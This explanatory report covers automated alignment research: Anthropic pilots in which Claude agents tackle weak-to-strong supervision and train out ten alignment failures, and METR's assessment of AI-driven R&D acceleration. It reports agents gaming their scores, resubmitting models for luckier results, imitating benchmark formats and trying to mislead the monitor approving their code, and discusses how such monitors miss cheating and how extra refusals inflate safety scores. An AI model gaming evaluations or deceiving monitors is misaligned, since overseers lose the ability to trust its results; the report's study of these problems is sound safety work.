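The agents repeatedly found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data and others on how the agents received their scores. The authors had not predicted any of them.

Before the pilot, the researchers put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game, for example by removing patterns that gave answers away. When they closed a loophole the agents had found, the agents found others. A playbook that protects a metric only against the tricks its writers can list would have failed here, even if those writers knew the problem well.

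Limiting the number of scores an agent could request stopped the gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten requests over hundreds of hours of research. At any limit that allowed useful work, the agents planned their requests more carefully and still gamed the score.

Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected, so the 0.97 does not come from a known trick, but Wen and colleagues do not estimate how many gamed entries they missed. They also found that testing on harder questions, a common safeguard, failed to expose methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data, because the harder questions contained the same patterns. They therefore recommend testing a discovered method on entirely new datasets.

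The problem has also come up elsewhere. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which groups of four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. In two of them, agents chased the score. The researcher in charge of one of these two first reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team discovered the score-chasing by pausing agents partway through and asking what they were trying to achieve.

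In the pilot's most successful project, the metric failed because the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests and used those to improve their methods, and they did much the same when the team ran the project again. The team's explanation is that, with no score left to raise, the agents could attend to what the researchers wanted. One project is too little to establish that, but a safety team could easily try giving some of its agents a question and no leaderboard.

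### Transfer to new data and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods discovered on chat data and tried them on the mathematics and coding data. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to add or remove parts. They also ran a third test on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, using the company's training infrastructure.

| Method | Test | Result |
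|---|---|---|
| Best method | Chat data used for the research | PGR 0.97 |
| Best method | Mathematics | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | Coding | PGR 0.47 |
| Second method | Mathematics | PGR 0.75 |
| Second method | Coding | Made matters worse |
| EM Posterior, PGR 0.78 on chat data | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

The best method did well on mathematics, and its coding result was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents had not used those datasets to develop the method, so these results are the strongest evidence that they found a real improvement. The second method failed on coding because it relies on the student's ability before training, which was much weaker for judging code.

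Wen and colleagues identify the method used in the production test as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best method's 0.97. Anthropic's summary, however, describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. No one has reported how the best method does on a production model.

EM Posterior is a method for correcting the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first has the untrained strong model choose between two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's choices using Bayes' rule. After training a student on the corrected labels, it repeats the estimate with that student's predictions.

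Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The corrected probability for A is:

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method therefore overrules the teacher. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the same calculation would yield 0.42, and the teacher's choice would stand. This is roughly what went wrong with Sonnet 4. The base model's preferences on the production data were too weak for the method to correct many labels.

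Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way. They had the model answer with a single letter and did not try letting it reason first. They may be right, but until someone tests this, the pilot has no example of a gain that carried over to a production model. One failure is also not enough to conclude that the agents' methods generally fail on production models, since the model, the data and the training system all changed at once.

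The practical lesson for a playbook is to test a method on the target model before the end of the project. A team that waits until the end may only then discover that its method depended on something the small models had and the large one lacks. The team could also check in advance how strong the base model's preferences are, probably with far less compute than a full training run.

### Was the comparison with people fair?

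The two researchers only tuned four known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the old ones. The 0.23 therefore measures what a week of tuning could get out of existing methods, not what two people could have invented in that time. MDL Curriculum suggests that they could have found a fairly simple improvement.

The agents also worked far more hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. Nobody has tested this, and running many experiments is what agents are good for, so the objection is weaker than it looks. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost in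 total. The budgets were similar by that measure, though the human figure leaves out computing.

The agents also had the advantage of unlimited scoring. The best score from many attempts is partly luck, and Wen and colleagues accept that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. As a rough estimate, if each PGR had a random error of 0.075, as in the earlier example, and the agents submitted 1,000 equally good methods, the best would score about 0.24 too high on average. That is substantial, but it accounts for only a third of the gain from 0.23 to 0.97. The result on mathematics also makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

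The human baseline came from two of the authors, who were also building the agents. Nothing suggests that they held back, but they had less reason to maximize the baseline than an outside pair competing against the agents would have had. Two people are also too few to represent alignment researchers in general. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* therefore describes the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison".

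The pilot is good evidence that agents could make fast progress on this problem at a modest price, but it does not provide a speedup figure for a playbook. Calculating one would require knowing how long people would have taken to reach 0.97, and including the hours the researchers spent building the tasks, closing loopholes and checking the winning methods. A fairer repeat would give several outside researchers the same freedom to invent, computing budget and access to scores as the agents, then test everyone's best method once on data no one had used.

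### Evaluation as the next bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers would spend their time finding data, models and metrics that agents can work on for days without overfitting (improving the score in ways that do not carry over). Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying.

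The researchers' experience supports this for problems where results can be scored. The agents had plenty of ideas, and some agents succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail. The difficulties were in the evaluation. Two of the three datasets were unsuitable because the agents could score well on them without using the weak teacher.

Clark thinks setting research directions was the only meaningful thing people did, and asks when AI will take that over too. This gives the directions too much credit, because agents without them still did far better than the human baseline. People also chose the problem, built the scorer and found the entries in which agents had gamed it.

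The claim is less convincing for problems without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on a newer Claude model than the pilot's, did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected both results. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, and when reviews pointed out design flaws, they added caveats instead of designing a better study. Their judgement about what to try next was still a bottleneck. The graders knew that agents had written the papers they were grading, but found them unambiguously poor.

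Designing an evaluation calls for the same kind of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places the April pilot in an early stage of automation, in which people still set the targets and decide whether results generalize. It classes measuring the right thing as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If Wen and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, agents will leave people with more of the work in which errors are hardest to notice.

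Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong supervision method that works across many domains could eventually train agents to assess less clear-cut work, such as whether a research project is well scoped, even though the people supervising them judge it imperfectly. The method would have to carry over to stronger models and to tasks without a trusted score. The production test attempted only the transfer to stronger models.

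In the meantime, a safety team can practise designing evaluations. Wen and colleagues have released their code and datasets, so the team could start from those or build a scored version of one of its own problems. Before running agents on it, the designers would write down every way they can think of to game the score. A colleague would then go through the agents' work and count the tricks missing from the list. Repeating this on a few problems would give the team some idea of how far to trust its next metric.

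## Anthropic's pilot on ten alignment failures

The April pilot did not show whether agents would do as well on problems other than the one Anthropic had picked for them. On 28 August 2026 the company published a second pilot, in which Claude agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of AI models, mostly one kind at a time. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives the full account, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) summarises it. In most of the work, a strong Claude model improved small open models. One experiment was much closer to a crunch-time plan, because a Claude model aligned an unfinished version of a slightly stronger one.

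### From a literature survey to the leaderboard

Each run dealt with one failure in one target model, the model the agents were trying to improve. It went through these steps:

1. Four "librarian" agents searched the web for earlier methods and wrote each one up as a short recipe in a shared survey.
2. Five AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each read the survey, the leaderboard and a briefing that named the benchmarks but showed none of their questions. It ranked a few possible methods and chose one.
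3. The agent wrote a mini-paper explaining the method, the data and why it should work. The system froze this text before training began and attached it unchanged to the result.
4. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, or training data from the agent itself or from a larger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the mini-paper. Any later edit to the code required a new approval.
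5. The agent's program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
6. A separate evaluator scored the trained model. The held-out test sat in a user account that the agents had no permission to read, and they got back only overall scores.
7. The result went onto a shared forum and leaderboard with its code, so that other agents could build on it. The agent then began a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

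A run ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped rising. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents would cost about $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the chips used for training.

Without the ban on borrowed training data, the agents could write the training answers themselves, and a small model would improve just by copying Claude. That would not work at crunch time for a team whose newest model is stronger than any available teacher.

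Freezing the mini-paper stops an agent from inventing a reason for a result after seeing it. Medical researchers do much the same when they register a trial in advance. Freezing takes little effort, and a safety team could ask it of its agents or its people on almost any project.

There is less evidence about which other parts of the setup the agents need. In tests on one failure, the score was about six points lower without the forum and nearly nine points lower without the literature survey. But Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeat runs of the same version can differ by more than these amounts.

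### A score that depends on the weakest benchmark

For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. This is the PGR calculation with the untrained model's score in place of the weak teacher's and a perfect score as the ceiling.

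The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1:

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.064^(1/3) = 0.40

The ordinary average would be 1.7/3, or 0.57. The geometric mean is lower because one weak result lowers the product. If any fraction is zero or negative, the evaluator sets the overall score to zero.

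An agent therefore gains more by improving the weak fraction. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the overall score from 0.40 to 0.50, while raising one of the strong ones from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it only to 0.42. Under an ordinary average, both changes would raise the score equally.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens without this protection. They had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The agents' method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but did not fix the failure. When tested on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

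### Results on held-out tests, audits and larger models

Chen and colleagues chose target models with 2 to 7 billion parameters because these models had plenty of room to improve. The table shows the best method the agents found for each failure. Its last column gives the highest-scoring human idea, even if that idea failed the check on general abilities, as some did.

| Failure | What the model does | Agents' best | Best human idea |
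|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in its data | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% | 0% |
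| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | None submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

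For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The prompt injection test moved from plain text to an agent using tools, while the power-seeking test used unseen games from a collection the agents were already working on. Each held-out test covered the same underlying cause as the main benchmarks, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure, for example, did not have to stop it from lying when instructed to.

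To see whether the methods worked on larger models, Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to pick a leading method for each failure, then applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted, though the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the same methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the worst thing the target does, from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the fairest test in this part of the pilot because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

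The improvement varied a good deal. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A team that looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the two problems were about equally well solved.

The fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions. The evaluator disqualified a method if the model became clearly worse at college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but it tested each with only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all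 ten, even though some of the comparisons share a baseline. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safer. In two further week-long runs, twelve agents worked on ten failures at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Here the evaluator also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the smaller model, the best method that passed scored 22, on a scale where 20 can mean closing about a fifth of the gap on all ten failures. The highest-scoring method got 48 but failed the refusal check, as did 69 of the 73 methods the evaluator rejected in that run. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the safety score. A playbook therefore needs its checks for side effects ready before the agents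 start.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. The ideas covered seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times.

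The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 10.9. This average includes reward hacking, where the human ideas all scored zero and the agents' first method was better. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

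The people had no chance to iterate and never saw a score, so they could not find out that one benchmark had stayed at its baseline and brought the whole result down to zero. The agents also had trouble with this, taking 6.7 hours to get any valid method above zero on social bias, where all four human ideas scored zero. The agents' lead seems to come more from repeated attempts than from better first ideas.

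The best human idea for deception, for example, was close to the agents' best method. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. These pairs make the model respond to whether the statement is true, when it might otherwise learn to contradict anything a user adds to a question. A person might well add that refinement after seeing a first attempt fail.

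For deception, comparing the best results on each side gives 82% for the agents and 68% for people. Anthropic's summary reports a wider gap, 85% to 20%, but its figure for the agents averages the best result from each of several runs, while its figure for people averages every human idea.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They gave 30 new runs one human idea each and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a test on jailbreaks, giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea did not help either. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they settled on one family of methods as the other teams did.

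Every run began with a survey of published human research, so this result does not show that human ideas are useless to agents. It suggests that when a problem has a good literature and solutions can be scored quickly, eight hours of an expert's time adds little to what the agents can already read. The expert might do more good by building another benchmark.

### How much luck is in the best of 150 scores

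As in the April pilot, the agents' best scores are partly due to luck. Each is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the agents' results upwards. The size of this bias can be roughly estimated.

Suppose a failure has three benchmarks of 200 questions, about the average size in the pilot, and the untrained model scores 0.5 on each. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and truly raise the score to 0.8, which closes 0.6 of the gap.

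- The standard error of one benchmark score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.028.
- The gap is 0.5 wide, so the error in the fraction closed is 0.028/0.5, or 0.057.
- Combining three benchmarks divides the error by √3, which leaves 0.033.
- The highest of 150 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the true value, and 2.65 × 0.033 is 0.087.

The winner would therefore seem to close about 69% of the gap when it really closes 60%. The bias from this source should usually be smaller, because real methods differ in quality and all of them face the same questions. But training twice with the same method also gives slightly different models. If that variation is as large as the error from the questions, the bias rises to about 12 points.

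A bias of 9 to 12 points cannot explain the agents' lead of 57 points on jailbreaks or 64 on prompt injection, but it could account for most of the 14-point lead on deception. The same kind of bias affects the best human ideas much less, because each was the best of at most seven and its score came from three training runs.

The 14-point lead on sycophancy is even less secure, because the overall score is a geometric mean, which magnifies errors on a benchmark with a low score. The winning method closed 68% and 33% of the gap on two of the three benchmarks, so its overall score of 26% implies about 8% on the third. With 200 questions and a baseline of 0.5, the standard error on that 8% would be about 7 points. If the true figure were 2%, the overall score would be 17%, not far above the best human idea's 12%.

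The Petri audits give some direct evidence that the top of the leaderboard is partly luck. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7 (lower is safer), a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and they point out that the benchmarks may just stop being informative above a certain score.

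The remedy is again to test the chosen methods on fresh questions. The held-out tests check the claim that the methods beat an untrained model, and running the best human ideas on the same tests would check the comparison with people.

### Claude Sonnet 5 aligns an early Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues tried out the crunch-time plan of using one model to help align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved partway through training. It had received some initial training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

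The rules differed from those of the main runs:

- The agent worked on all ten failures together, and the evaluator rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.
- A Petri audit replaced the public benchmarks, because Anthropic's strongest models already work as agents and their behaviour matters more than their test answers.
- The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.
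- The agent could create training data but could not change the training method, which kept each attempt quick and cheap.

The agent tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early checkpoint and a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best dataset contained about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets.

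Other developers have used far more data than the agent did. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 125 times as many examples as the agent. Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, nearly 600 times as many. Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but that figure is hard to interpret because production training has to deal with much more than ten failures and the agent started from a checkpoint that already had alignment training.

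The 65% and the 72% are also not quite comparable. The agent spent 60 hours raising its score on this audit, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is partly due to the luck described above. A new audit of both models, with scenarios written by someone else, would be a fairer comparison.

The released model is not a standard of safety either. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, thezvi writes that it was somewhat worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection, one of the ten failures. At crunch time there would be no released version of the new model to compare with, so the team would have to decide in advance what audit score is good enough.

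Chen and colleagues did not measure several things that such a decision would depend on:

- whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which rewards a model for getting results and could wear the improvement away
- failures outside the ten, such as political bias
- failures too rare or too new to have a test
- abilities other than mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions
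- behaviour in real use, for which an audit is only a substitute

The two models were also close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can do this for a slightly stronger one in the same family, on failures that people have already defined. A playbook could include repeating the exercise with each new generation, and with a wider gap between the models, to find out where it stops working.

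*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned, from empirical research, which runs experiments, and conceptual research, which works out what to aim for. The runs on small models were empirical research, while Sonnet 5 was doing direct alignment work. Cotton-Barratt argues that the types differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned agent could do. An untrustworthy agent in the small-model runs might produce a bad recipe, but people could examine it before using it on anything important. An agent doing Sonnet 5's job writes the data that shapes its own successor, so it needs much closer checking, even though the daily work looks almost the same.

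### A narrower title and the problems ahead

Chen and colleagues gave the preprint version on arXiv a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It drops "reliably", and "well-characterized" limits the claim to failures that researchers have already defined and can measure. They also worded the text more carefully, writing that the agents "largely" preserve general capability and describing the human methods as "one-shot".

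They also changed their explanation of why this work is fairly safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that agents under pressure to perform will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the first version, they replied that here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they refer only to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. The later wording is more accurate because language models grade some of the benchmarks and people chose all of them.

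Chen and colleagues expect automated alignment training to run into three problems. One is that agents need a test score to raise, and some failures have no test. A failure may lack one because it is new in the strongest models or was too minor in weaker ones for anyone to study. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures, using past generations as practice, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation. A safety team could rehearse this step now by taking a recently reported failure and timing how long it needs to build a test it trusts. It could then correct its playbook if, for example, the playbook allows three days for work that took six weeks.

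Slow feedback is another problem. If training each method takes half an hour, five agents with one chip each can do at most 480 training runs in 48 hours. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, 480 attempts on the same five chips would take 288 days. More chips would shorten this, but capabilities could still improve faster than alignment, because feedback on them is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that the long ones go to the most promising ideas.

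The remaining problem is that agents gamed their scores. After the runs, an AI monitor read the full record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which deliberately exploits the best-of-many bias. In the others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code, and a few did both. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

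The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor depended heavily on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They recommend building better monitoring systems, testing them against AIs that simulate bad intentions, and training agents whose reasoning is easier to follow. A team that plans to rely on a monitor like this can test it beforehand by adding known examples of cheating to old records and counting how many it finds.

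## Measuring the speedup inside a working lab

Anthropic's two pilots measured how well agents solved problems people had prepared for them, but did not show whether agents speed up a whole company's research. METR studied that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change.

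### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their account of what Anthropic showed them, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic progress, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes, and staff surveys broken down by team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the most sensitive topics were off limits.

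Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, and METR called the information it received relatively narrow. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, helped analyse it and gave feedback. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's reliance on two insiders seems the greater weakness, since they knew far better than METR which records existed.

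On the other hand, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Two slopes on one index

METR's main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, explains, the index uses item response theory to merge many benchmarks, some of them private. In its basic form, the theory gives each model a capability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b, and predicts the model's score:

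expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model with θ equal to b should score 50%. Because all the benchmarks share one scale, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the old one fails every hard test and the new one passes every easy test.

METR compared how fast the index θ rose before and after October 2025. In an invented example from Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so progress is twice as fast. METR's actual ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall judgement was a wider range, 1.3 to 3, to allow for doubts about the method.

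The estimate depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The higher figure could mean that progress is still speeding up, or that a few recent scores strongly affect the slope.

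The philosopher Toby Ord offers a specific version of the second possibility, which Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. He argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9. Over one year, that difference equals half a year of progress at the old rate, so a single jump of that size could explain it.

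The baseline is open to question too. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By its measures, reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, but Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025. More than half of the baseline period therefore predates Anthropic's reasoning models, and progress was probably slower then. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

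Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. But METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version still gave a result near 2.

The AECI may also miss some of the progress that matters most for research. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Model 2 only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, even though Model 2 did much better than earlier models on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Because the AECI favours work that is easy to check, it gives little information about the hard-to-supervise tasks in a safety playbook.

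### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR does not think they could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and the researchers METR interviewed described large gains. One said that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", which is how METR's players expected to work with their imaginary agents.

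The timing alone is weak evidence, because AI did not cause all of the early gains. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first model clearly above the trend, it interviewed the people responsible and credited the gains it could identify to human research. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80% figure is for October 2026, after AI's share had grown, and should not be applied to the whole year.

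Most of AI's contribution still comes from helping people. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw signs that this might change soon. For now, Anthropic's experience is evidence about the early part of crunch time, when people still choose what to try.

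### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. It warned that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

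In reply to Ord's objection, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, said that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had left in. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR may well be right, but outsiders can check only the part of its case that it considers weaker. The 80% is even harder to check, because most of the reasoning behind it is missing.

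McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Those details would also help a safety team write a playbook. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it got more information. The analysis behind that finding is redacted too, so a team trying to work out which step will be slowest learns almost nothing about how the steps compare.

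### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than the index shows. Those using its most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

Amdahl's law seems to reconcile the two figures. If AI makes half of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speedup is:

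1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

Using 52% of the process instead of half gives 1.9, exactly METR's ratio. This match is consistent with the employees being right about their own work while the other half of the process, such as waiting for experiments, holds the company back, but it does not prove it.

But nobody measured the 52%. It is simply the share that makes the answer come out right, and a suitable share exists for almost any self-report:

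| Speedup that staff report | Share of the process needed for 1.9x overall |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 71% |
| 6 times | 57% |
| 12 times | 52% |
| 100 times | 48% |

The calculation therefore cannot distinguish an accurate report from one that is wrong by a factor of four. It also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, whereas METR attributes about 80% of it to AI. Counting only that portion reduces AI's effect to about 1.6 times, and the share of work that would have to speed up 12-fold to produce that effect falls to 41%.

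In a July note on Anthropic's productivity figures, METR (2026) used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that assumes researchers can get more done by using more of whatever has become plentiful. If coding took up half of their time before AI, the overall gain is the square root of the gain in code. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which implies an overall gain of 2.8. For a 12-fold gain, the formula gives 3.5, above the top of METR's interval for the company's progress. Amdahl's law gives a different answer because it assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

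Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. METR adds in a note that AI may write longer code than people do, and that it may speed up work on low-stakes code more than on high-stakes code. Allowing for the second possibility lowers the estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7.

The self-reports are less reliable still. They came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. METR calls the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the company's gain. Developers in METR's first randomized trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. A few enthusiastic answers can also raise the average. LessWrong user wunan quotes a summary of an earlier Anthropic survey in which power users reported a median gain of 2-fold and a mean of over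 3-fold. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that the answers provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Even accurate self-reports would not measure the same thing as METR's comparison. The employees compared their work with how they imagined working without AI, whereas METR compared the company's recent progress with its progress when employees already had weaker AI. A researcher who uses agents to run ten marginal experiments may feel ten times as productive but hardly change the next model. METR's tabletop exercise showed a similar gap between output and finished projects.

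### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

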